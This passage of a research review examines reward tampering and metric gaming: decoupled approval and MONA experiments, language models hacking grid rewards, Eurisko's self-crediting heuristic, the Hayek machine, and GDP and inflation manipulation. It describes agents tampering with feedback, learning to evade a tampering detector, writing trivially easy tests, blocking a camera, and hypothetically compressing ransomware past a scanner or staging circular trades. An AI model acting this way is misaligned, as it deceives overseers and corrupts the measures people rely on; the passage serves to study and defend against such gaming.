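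In the diagram, issuing money and selling goods follow the same path, from the agent's action to the state of the world to the reward. The designs leave this path open because without it the agent would have no reason to run the shop. They close the paths that pass through the reward function or a false reading of the world, but issuing money uses neither, so the designs don't prevent it.

The model therefore partly supports each side of the 2008 dispute. Under the right assumptions, a current-reward agent has no motive to rewrite its reward function, as Tim expected, but it still wants the new dollars, as the critic replied. Everitt and colleagues say that designers who follow their principles still face the problem of specifying a good reward function.

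Direct learning comes closest to helping with issuance. An agent unsure what its owner means by income could treat the owner's alarm at the new dollars as evidence that they don't count. But it would draw that conclusion only if the designer had correctly specified how owners' reactions relate to their wishes, so the difficulty becomes interpreting the feedback instead of writing the rule.

### Decoupled approval

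These designs specify what an agent should maximise, but developers also need a way to train it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method. A supervisor scores each action for its overall merit, including its long-term effects, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. However, an action can still corrupt the record of its own approval.

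To remove the incentive to tamper, a decoupled agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It performs one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor gives 10 points to trading and −10 to editing the approval record, and an edit adds 50 points to the next score recorded. If the agent asks about the action it performs, editing earns −10 + 50 = 40 points and beats trading. With decoupling, an edit adds the 50 points to whichever action the agent asked about, raising trading to 60 or editing to 40. Because the two actions are drawn independently, the bonus raises both average scores equally, and trading keeps its 20-point lead.

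The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which an agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
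| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and decoupled approval matched that rate. Both approval rows use policy gradients, a common training algorithm. With Q-learning, another algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Approval without decoupling already achieved much of the improvement over standard training. An agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing by going to find the blocks, and the approval agents tampered only when they came across blocks on their way to the apples.

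Training an agent against an auditor can teach it to evade the auditor, as happened with this detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Training with decoupling took roughly 100 million steps, and the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to supply comparable judgements, often about actions the agent never takes. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval score whatever action the agent asks about, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An agent that edited the record to say "approve all edits" would violate this assumption.

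### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", relies on the short horizon without the decoupling. At each step the agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

Suppose the shop's agent could obtain write access to the ledger on Monday and enter a false receipt on Tuesday. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's step with Tuesday's gain, so the agent learns to prepare the fraud. MONA credits Monday's step only with the reward and approval it receives on Monday, so the agent has no incentive to prepare unless the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA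 also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step, such as entering the receipt when the agent already has write access.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on independent ones.
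- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more or less favourably. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.
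- In a grid called Camera Dropbox, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original team's published data. After ordinary training, a neural network agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

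Farquhar and colleagues also discuss an agent trained to make a profit using a computer. Suppose it discovers that it can earn money by sending ransomware emails, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then train it against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would get no credit for the compression, because it would not look useful to the overseer.

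MONA's main drawback is serious for market-style goals, because its approval must not depend on what an action actually led to. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hinting about nationality returned. A year-end bank balance is also a result, so an owner who used MONA could not use it to reward steps taken in January. Somebody would have to judge those steps by how promising they looked, so the agent would miss profitable strategies that nobody understood in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compare these to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before it proved brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures developers could still detect and patch.

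The researchers' one experiment with a market was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each kept the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled a high limit by opening with a bid of 0.0001. But they settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion. The researchers suspect a problem with their training set-up.

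### Successors in 2026

The Camera Dropbox agent learned from ideal approval scores, which a real owner won't have. Heath replaced them with the predictions of a trained model. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and the agents mostly failed at the task. An agent that rarely pushes one box into a hole is unlikely to work out how to block a camera first, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

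Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a set of older grid environments. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can also reach a spot from which every tomato looks watered. Using that spot is a simple case of input tampering. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 13.26 when counting the tomatoes that looked watered, but only 3.41 when counting those it had actually watered. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures.

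The prompts did not state the task, so some of the gap may exist because the models did not know the goal. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in another grid, where a boat should complete laps but can collect reward by moving back and forth. Telling the Qwen model to complete laps raised its true score from −9.06 to 21.96. A version of Qwen trained to reason at length scored 48.42 without that instruction.

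They then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, and the gap between observed and true reward widened. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding behaviour quickly, and they settled into it before discovering the intended one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and finer attribution of reward to individual steps did not fix this.

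## Early AI programs with internal economies: Eurisko and the Hayek machine

Each agent in these grid experiments learned from one reward signal. In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers built AI programs out of many small competing parts, each with its own running score. A higher score gave a part more influence over what the program did next. The scores worked much like bank balances, and some parts raised theirs without doing anything useful.

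### A heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program's work on set theory, chip design and fleets for a space war game, among other subjects. One heuristic was to try generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Heuristics could also be applied to other heuristics, so Eurisko could write new ones, test them and discard those that failed.

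Eurisko gave its concepts, including its heuristics, a "worth" between 0 and 1000. The energy gun, a weapon in the war game, started at 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. A heuristic's worth was supposed to reflect how useful it had been, and Eurisko gave more computing time to heuristics with higher worth.

To assign credit, Eurisko also had to record what had produced each concept, which it did in a "creator" slot. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but a growing number later contained the names of heuristics.

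One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached almost the maximum worth. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it did so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Like an agent that types zeros into its bank balance, H59 altered a record, but it did so without planning. Eurisko generated H59 while experimenting with new heuristics, and the scoring system promoted it because it happened to write its name where credit was assigned. Current-reward optimisation removes an agent's motive to tamper, so it would not have stopped H59, which had no motive. Lenat had to change either the scoring or what heuristics could access.

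He found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could modify any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program couldn't modify. During the work on fleets, he also reviewed the results about every 12 hours of running time, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked.

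Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, argued that protected code solves the problem only if it includes everything that assigns worth. Eurisko could not then improve its own standards of judgement, which was much of the reason for letting heuristics modify one another. A ban on crediting oneself would also still allow kickbacks. If heuristic A gives high ratings to heuristic B's discoveries, and B lists A as a co-discoverer, both gain worth without either crediting itself.

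Miller and Drexler traced the problem to worth being created from nothing. Raising H59's worth to almost 1000 didn't lower any other heuristic's worth. They proposed a currency that heuristics couldn't create and would have to spend on computing time and each other's services. Two heuristics that only rewarded each other would then run out of money.

### Rules that pay for the right to act

John Holland of the University of Michigan had already designed a system of payments between rules. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) applies it to classifier systems, which consist of many simple rules that run in parallel. When certain messages appear, a rule posts a message of its own, which can trigger other rules or an action in the outside world.

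Each rule has a "strength", which serves as its money. When messages match a rule's conditions, it bids a fraction of its strength, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction. Only the highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. Payments pass back along a chain of rules, like buckets along a line of people.

Suppose a rule has a strength of 80 and bids one-eighth of it, or 10. If the rules it triggers pay it 12, its strength rises to 82. If it receives 12 each time, its strength keeps rising towards 96, where its bid would also be 12. A rule's strength therefore comes to reflect how much later rules pay it. The money ultimately comes from rewards paid by the outside world, which take many repetitions to reach the early rules in a long chain.

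Holland considered a parasitic rule that posts the message another rule responds to, without bringing about the situation the other rule needs. The other rule often can't act, and when that happens the parasite pays its bid and receives nothing. Its strength falls until it can no longer compete. However, Holland set aside the case in which the parasite and a useful rule are active at the same time.

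The bucket brigade divides each outside reward equally among all the rules active when the reward arrives, so useless rules can profit by being active at the same time as a useful one. Suppose the reward is 60 and each active rule has paid 10 to act. A useful rule acting alone makes a profit of 50. If four useless rules are also active, each of the five receives 12 and makes a profit of 2.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons, in which any rule can profit by being active at the right time, even if its action does harm. In the example, 60 comes in and 60 goes out, so the rules create no money. The useless rules gain because nothing establishes which rule the reward belongs to.

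### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum introduced the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). It is a market in which prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber had already required rules to conserve credit, and Baum added strict property rights.

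In Baum and Durdanovic's version, each agent is a short program with some wealth, and the machine auctions the whole puzzle to one agent at a time:

1. Every agent simulates its program on the current state of the puzzle and estimates the value of the result. It bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, which until then owned the puzzle.
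3. The new owner makes its moves and keeps any reward that the puzzle pays out.
4. The machine holds another auction, and the owner receives the winning bid.

An owner can keep its ownership by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Useless agents can't share in a reward by being active when it arrives, because only the owner can act or collect.

Payments between agents don't change the total amount of money. New money enters only as a reward for solving a puzzle. Money leaves through a small tax on computing time and through the first winning bid on each puzzle, which goes to the outside world because there is no previous owner. New agents don't bring in money. A rich agent creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it starting capital, and typically takes a tenth of the copy's profits. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, which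 describes a reimplementation of the machine, specifies that the capital comes out of the parent's wealth. In Baum and Durdanovic's version, the machine deletes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

If the agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward that comes from outside. Most agents start as random code and accept many unprofitable trades, but those agents lose their money and disappear.

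### Results in Blocks World

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The agents have to reproduce the colours of the first stack, the template, in the second by moving one block at a time among the last three stacks, and then declare that they are done. A correct copy of a stack of *n* blocks earns a reward of *n*, and anything else earns nothing.

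Three main types of agent evolved. Cleaners removed wrong blocks from the second stack, stackers added correct ones, and closers declared the puzzle finished. Hundreds of agents could act in sequence before any reward arrived. After about a week of training on a 450 MHz computer, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block templates and three colours.

In these runs, the agents could use a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the machine solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. A neural network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method solved puzzles of four blocks without the function and eight with it, on an easier version that didn't require the declaration. The Hayek machine learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, but then stopped improving.

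Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that an earlier version of the Hayek machine could solve Blocks World puzzles of any size when it received rewards for partial progress. The 2000 version did not use those rewards, so its designers only had to check the finished stack.

### One round of payments

Suppose a cleaner, a stacker and a closer each have 100 units, and the template has 100 blocks. This example ignores the tax and the parents' share of profits. The cleaner wins the first auction with a bid of 20, paid to the outside world. The stacker then buys the puzzle from the cleaner for 50, and the closer buys it from the stacker for 90. The closer declares the puzzle finished and collects the reward of 100.

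The first column of the table shows the resulting profits. They add up to 80, which is the reward minus the opening payment. In the second column, the closer buys at the same price but declares the puzzle finished while the stack is still wrong.

In the third column, a bug lets the closer add 150 units to its own wealth. The closer bids 120 and again makes a false declaration.

| Agent | Solved, money conserved | Failed, money conserved | Failed, closer creates 150 |
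|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Stacker | +40 | +40 | +70 |
| Closer | +10 | −90 | +30 |
| All three | +80 | −20 | +130 |

If money is conserved, the failed closer has only 10 units left and can't repeat the mistake at a similar price. If it can create credit, all three agents make more money in total than they did by solving the puzzle. A competent closer can't pay more than 100 without making a loss, so it can't outbid the closer that creates money, and the stacker has no reason to prefer the competent one as a buyer. The closer that creates money gains genuine units that others accept, like the AI in the 2008 argument that has the Federal Reserve print dollars. Here the false wealth also spreads to agents that have broken no rule.

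### What happened when the designers relaxed the rules

Baum and Durdanovic found that the machine learned to exploit any way of creating money. It did so when new agents brought in money from outside the system and, more than once, when bugs in the code created money. In each case, the agents stopped cooperating to solve puzzles. Destroying money also caused trouble, as when too high a tax on computing time made the economy collapse into essentially random agents.

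One test of property rights had the Hayek machine draw each auction's winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids, instead of always choosing the highest bidder. An owner could then lose the puzzle to a lower bidder. These runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the built-in counting function.

The comparison is good evidence that both rules matter in this design, because the runs with random winners were otherwise identical to the successful ones. It doesn't show that every internal economy needs strict conservation. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) revived the auction with agents that share a language model but have different prompts. Each new agent receives some starting wealth, which the published procedure doesn't subtract from any other agent. Even so, on a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents restricted to short answers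 improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run.

Its average after training was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored alone without those restrictions. The auctions contributed less than replacing failed agents did. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without new agents designed to correct the failures of bankrupt ones. The extra starting wealth may do little damage because the designers limit how much agents can draw on it by capping the population and charging every agent rent.

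### How far conservation protects the measure

When money is conserved, the kickbacks Miller and Drexler describe can't make a group of agents richer overall, however large the group, because payments between members cancel out. The group can grow richer only if money comes in from outside. Wash trades between members cancel out too, but they still add to recorded sales, so conservation protects a score based on wealth but not one based on trading volume.

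A group with some outside income can still crowd out better agents. If a stacker and a closer share their winnings, they can trade with each other at 500 units, which costs the pair nothing and prices out every rival closer. Qi and colleagues point out that a cartel can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as its dealings with outsiders don't lose money overall.

Prices can also become misleading even when no agent creates money. An agent might pay 95 for a position that will eventually earn a reward of only 60, because it expects the next buyer to pay 100. Qi and colleagues fix each agent's bid when it enters the market, and note that Baum found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles. They prove that overpriced agents eventually go bankrupt, but the proof assumes that the payoffs from winning follow a stable pattern, which they don't in a bubble.

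A conservation rule also needs a secure ledger. If Eurisko had used a conserved currency, a heuristic with access to all its code could have changed its own balance. The Hayek machine's agents had no such access. They could do arithmetic, run tests and loops, look at blocks, pick them up, drop them and end the puzzle. The ledger still needs protected code, but that code only has to check that one balance falls by as much as another rises. It can be much simpler than the code Lenat would have needed to protect every judgement of worth.

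Internal accounting rules don't protect the reward that comes from outside. In Blocks World, the program compares the second stack with the template and pays if they match. The rules forbid agents from moving the template's blocks. Otherwise, agents might have taken both stacks apart until they matched. The program would have paid them, every later payment would have balanced, and the agents that spoiled the template would have multiplied. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a later version of the machine, with a different kind of auction, for which researchers proved that a market in equilibrium produces the policy that earns the most outside reward. That proof offers no protection if the reward itself is wrong.

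Miller and Drexler accepted this dependence. In their proposal, outside funders decide what to pay for, and those decisions define the problem the system must solve. They expected people to be the ultimate funders, and warned that fraud would remain possible because no simple rule can determine whether a seller delivered what it promised.

Eurisko's success in the war game shows that a program can exploit gaps in an outside test. Players designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits, under rules more than a hundred pages long. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and was happy with the loopholes, since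 the aim was to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare. The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's advantages, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

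## National output as a target

Payments between the Hayek machine's agents cancelled out, so a group couldn't get rich by passing money in a circle. Circular payments don't always cancel out in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a given period. Whether they add to GDP depends on how statisticians classify the buyer. An agent told to maximise GDP could therefore raise it without producing more.

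### How statisticians compute GDP

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up an economy's spending on final goods, its incomes or its value added, and in principle all three totals agree. A business's *value added* is the value of its output minus what it buys from other businesses and uses up in production. Suppose a forester sells timber to a carpenter for $200, and the carpenter makes it into a table and sells it to a family for $500. Sales total $700, but GDP rises by only $500, of which the forester added $200 and the carpenter $300. The timber is an *intermediate* purchase, and counting it separately would count it twice because the table's price already includes it. The table is a *final* purchase, a category that covers household consumption, government consumption, investment and exports.

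Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so an agent could raise it just by causing inflation. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, usually with a deflator, but this works only if statisticians can tell how much of a price increase reflects better quality.

### Two agents that sell to each other

Suppose two AI agents each run a consultancy. Agent A writes a report for agent B and charges $1 million, and B does the same for A. Neither has gained any money. The effect on GDP depends on how statisticians record the two purchases:

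| Treatment of the purchases | A's value added | B's value added | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are business inputs | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A's is an input, B's is final consumption | $0 | $1 million | +$1 million |
| Both are final consumption | $1 million | $1 million | +$2 million |

In the first row, each agent produces $1 million of output and uses up $1 million of inputs. In the last row, neither agent has inputs to subtract. If the agents repeated that exchange every day for a year, they would add $730 million to GDP.

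An agent therefore has a reason to manipulate how the buyer is classified. An agent that works for a company normally buys inputs, but it could make its purchases look final by paying from its owner's personal account. It could also have the company record the report as software that will last for years, which counts as investment. GDP is "gross", so statisticians don't subtract the software's later loss of value.

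Taxes would make this expensive. Consumption doesn't reduce taxable profit, so at a tax rate of 25% each agent would owe $250,000 per exchange. That would deter an agent whose goal was profit, but one whose goal was GDP would keep paying until it ran out of money.

The $2 million belongs in GDP if the reports are real and the buyers are final consumers, but if the reports are blank, the agents are wash trading. The invoices could look identical in both cases, so the statisticians would need to know what the agents delivered and who used it.

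Even real work can raise GDP without making anyone better off. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* suggested that parents who look after their own children could hire babysitters and take jobs as babysitters themselves. The children would get the same amount of care, but GDP would include two new jobs. The commenter also described a couple who rent their own house from each other. British statisticians already count homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, so this swap would not add to GDP. They could treat childcare the same way, but they would have to estimate the hours and the wage, and an agent could try to influence those estimates.

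### Choosing the prices

To compare real output in two years, statisticians have to value both years' goods at the same prices, and the choice of prices can greatly change the result. According to the LessWrong post, electronics that would have cost millions of dollars in 1984 are now commonplace. At 1984 prices, US output has grown by several orders of magnitude since then, almost entirely because of electronics. At 2024 prices, the digital electronics made before about 2004 are worth almost nothing, so they contributed almost no growth during the internet boom.

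In the 1990s, US statisticians switched to *chaining*. They calculate each year's growth twice, at that year's prices and at the previous year's, take the geometric mean of the two results, and multiply the yearly figures together. The post tests this on an invented two-good economy that ends exactly where it started. The last three columns below compare output measured at two fixed sets of prices with the chained index.

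| Year | Good A: price, amount | Good B: price, amount | Output at year 1 prices | Output at year 3 prices | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, 10 | $10, 1 | $20 | $101 | 100 |
| 2 | $1, 1 | $10, 10 | $101 | $20 | 505 |
| 3 | $10, 1 | $1, 10 | $101 | $20 | 505 |
| 4 | $10, 10 | $1, 1 | $20 | $101 | 2,550 |
| 5 | $1, 10 | $10, 1 | $20 | $101 | 2,550 |

Between years 1 and 2, output rises by 405% at year 1 prices and falls by 80% at year 3 prices. An agent that could choose the base year could therefore report a boom instead of a slump. Chaining removes that choice, but the chained index shows growth of about 2,450% over the whole period, even though year 5 is identical to year 1. The index rises whenever people switch to the good that is expensive at the time, and it doesn't fall when the prices later swap.

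An agent with a large enough budget could run this loop deliberately. The post suggests, as a joke, that the US government could rotate the goods it overpays for. The post estimates that spending $100 billion in peak years would add about $40 billion, or 0.15% of GDP, to growth in an average year, and could keep doing so indefinitely. This would be metric gaming, since every purchase would be real and the statisticians would follow their own rules.

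Another commenter pointed out that speculators could spoil the scheme by buying each good when cheap and selling it when expensive, which would smooth out prices. The loop would therefore need services or perishable goods, which speculators can't store. Valuing everything at the prices of one fixed year removes the loop but brings back the problem with electronics. People in the discussion had looked for a practical method that avoided both problems and hadn't found one.

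### Governments that report their own growth

Governments are in a similar position to an agent scored on GDP, because voters and investors judge them partly by figures that their own agencies produce. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite records of night-time light to estimate how much autocracies exaggerate their GDP growth. Light is a useful check because it generally increases as economies grow and is much harder to fake than a statistic.

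Martinez tested whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. This comparison doesn't assume that light measures output exactly. In an invented example, 10% more light might go with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and about 4% more in autocracies. If nothing else explained the difference, the autocracies would be overstating their growth by about a third.

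The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%. Over 21 years, an economy growing at 2% a year expands by 52%, but the reported rate would imply 75%. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), Martinez said that only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies were democracies according to the official figures, but ten were after adjusting for the overstatement.

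An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), tested several other differences between autocracies and democracies that might affect light, including urbanisation, access to electricity and the mix of industries. None accounted for the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more incentive to exaggerate, in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that initially qualified for aid from the World Bank's fund for the poorest, it appeared only after their income passed the limit for that aid, when a high figure could no longer cost them money.

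Martinez also found that the gap appeared only in the parts of GDP that rely on the government's own figures, which are investment and government spending. It did not appear in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly confirm. This is the strongest evidence for deliberate manipulation, because a general difference in how countries use light would probably affect those parts too.

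The 35% estimate is less certain because it treats democracies as the honest baseline. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues found that democracies over-report growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in voters' support for the government. If democracies do over-report, the 35% is only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and autocracies' total exaggeration is larger.

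The satellite data also have flaws. The economist John Gibson criticises the older series, which ended in 2013, because its images are blurred, its sensors were not calibrated and it can't distinguish between very bright places. Gibson found that newer data had 80% more power to predict GDP across almost 300 European regions. Blurring should matter less for Martinez, who used national averages, than for studies of single towns. The errors could explain the result only if they differed between autocracies and democracies. The draft reports that the result held in checks for changes of satellite and for the limit on brightness. Still, these flaws are a good reason not to treat the exact percentage as settled, and an even better reason not to use light to correct one country's figure for one year.

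### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's government interfered with its official consumer price index. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) dates the index's loss of credibility to January 2007. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, said that Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, had tried to get her to leave out decimal points (MercoPress, 2012). If prices rise by 1.9% a month and the agency records 1%, annual inflation appears to be 12.7% instead of 25.3%. Bevacqua says she lost her job for refusing to manipulate the data.

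In early 2012, Argentina's national statistics institute put annual inflation at 9.7%, while PriceStats, a private firm, put it at 24.4%. The institute said prices had risen by 44% since the start of 2007, and PriceStats said 137%. If PriceStats was right, using the official index to deflate Argentina's output would have overstated real output by about 65%, since 2.37 divided by 1.44 is about 1.65.

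The evidence against Argentina's official price index came from prices collected outside the government. For *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) gathered prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Including several countries helped distinguish a fault in the online method from a fault in Argentina's index.

The government also took action to silence private firms that published their own estimates, and Bevacqua, who had started her own index. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* quotes a letter in which the government argued that one firm's supposed errors could confuse consumers and merchants. An AI agent with enough influence might likewise find it easier to discredit an outside check than to pass it.

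Many people in Argentina worked out that the official inflation figures were wrong. Unions, including those in the public sector, used independent estimates when they negotiated pay. In a survey experiment in December 2012, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016) gave people different inflation estimates to test whether they would get useful information from figures they knew might be biased. Martinez describes the results as evidence that households interpreted such figures in a sophisticated way. This limits the harm to the public, but an agent rewarded for low official inflation would get the reward whether or not anyone believed the number.

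A new government suspended the official index in December 2015. Cavallo and Bertolotto filled the gap by joining the official series up to 2007 with an index of online prices.

### Betting on a measured number

Some people have proposed giving measures like GDP far more power. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes *futarchy*, a form of government in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and betting markets would choose the policies expected to raise it. The measure, which Hanson calls GDP+, could start with GDP and add things like leisure, health and the environment.

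Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 1, and speculators in two markets trade an asset that will eventually pay that many dollars. The exchange cancels all trades in the first market if a proposed policy fails, and all trades in the second if it becomes law. If the asset costs 62 cents in the first market and 60 cents in the second, speculators expect the policy to raise welfare. Under Hanson's basic rule, a policy becomes law when speculators clearly expect it to raise welfare.

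Hanson considered the objection that people would corrupt the measurement, citing a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and made a few enormous ones. He replied that much already depends on GDP, yet most rich countries keep corruption in its long-term measurement tolerable. He also suggested that several agencies measure welfare separately and that the government use the median. If three agencies report growth of 2.0%, 2.1% and 9.0%, the median is 2.1%, so corrupting one agency achieves little.

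He thought it would be hard to swing a policy decision by bribing statisticians. The briber would have to commit to changing the measurement only if the decision went one way. The briber would also need either enough money to move the market or a way to convince wealthy speculators of the plan without alerting the authorities.

This is a good answer to secret bribery, but a policy can also inflate the measure openly. Suppose someone proposes a subsidy for parents who pay each other for childcare. Speculators who expected it to raise measured GDP would profit by betting on it, even if they knew the children would be no better off. Hanson accepts that speculators would approve a policy that raised the measure without raising welfare. He would forbid the markets to approve anything that substantially changes how welfare is measured, but the subsidy would not change the statisticians' methods.

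Another of Hanson's safeguards could catch the childcare loophole. A second market would estimate welfare as representatives will define it in, say, a year, and could veto the policy. If speculators expected representatives to close the loophole by then, they would bet against the subsidy. This gives people a financial reason to find loopholes early, but it works only for loopholes that representatives will recognise and fix in time.

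Hanson also argued that any government guided by crude statistics faces the same problem, and that businesses manage it when they set targets for salespeople and managers. That is true, but people would search much harder under futarchy than under most governments for policies that raise the number, so they would probably find more gaps between the number and what it is meant to measure. Hanson's *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* describes Michael Abramowicz's alternative, in which markets predict whether people will later approve of a decision. This avoids a fixed formula, but gives anyone who wants a policy passed a reason to manipulate the people who will judge it later.

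### Protecting the figure

Independent statisticians are the most direct protection against the kind of interference seen in Argentina. In an extreme case of what can happen without independence, the Soviet authorities disliked the results of the 1937 census and executed the officials in charge. For an AI agent, independence would mean having no access to the statisticians' records and no control over their budget or jobs. But honest statisticians can still receive false invoices. If the two consultancies describe their purchases as consumption, three independent agencies that rely on the same invoices will all make the same mistake, and the median of their estimates will be wrong too.

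Outside proxies such as night-time light can expose false reports because they are independent of them. They work best as a check, because an agent scored on light could leave floodlights on in empty fields, and light would soon stop tracking output. Light also captures very little of the trade in software or advice, where AI agents could most easily stage transactions. Martinez recommends combining sources, including mobile phone data and other satellite measurements, and comparing the separate parts of official statistics.

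Publishing detailed figures may also reduce exaggeration. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compared the reported GDP of Chinese cities with their night-time light. Cities that posted articles with specific economic data on social media showed less sign of exaggeration, but articles about GDP without such data had no similar link. This is an association, so cities with honest figures may be more willing to publish them.

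A designer could also stop asking for as much GDP as possible. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing maximisation with *satisficing* (aiming for a level that is good enough) and using a range of social and environmental indicators. Their main concern is that endless growth would be harmful even if it were measured correctly, but the proposal would also reduce the reward for manipulation. An agent that needs 2% growth gains nothing by faking 20%, and if it must also meet targets for health and pollution, it can't succeed by manipulating the GDP figure alone.

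An AI agent given an output target would have a reason to cheat whenever it expected to miss the target. Martinez found that autocracies exaggerate growth more in years when it is low, which suggests that the temptation is greatest then. Targets the agent can reach honestly would therefore protect the figures better than ambitious ones, and auditors should look hardest at results that only just meet the target.

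## Payments between AI agents and staged transactions

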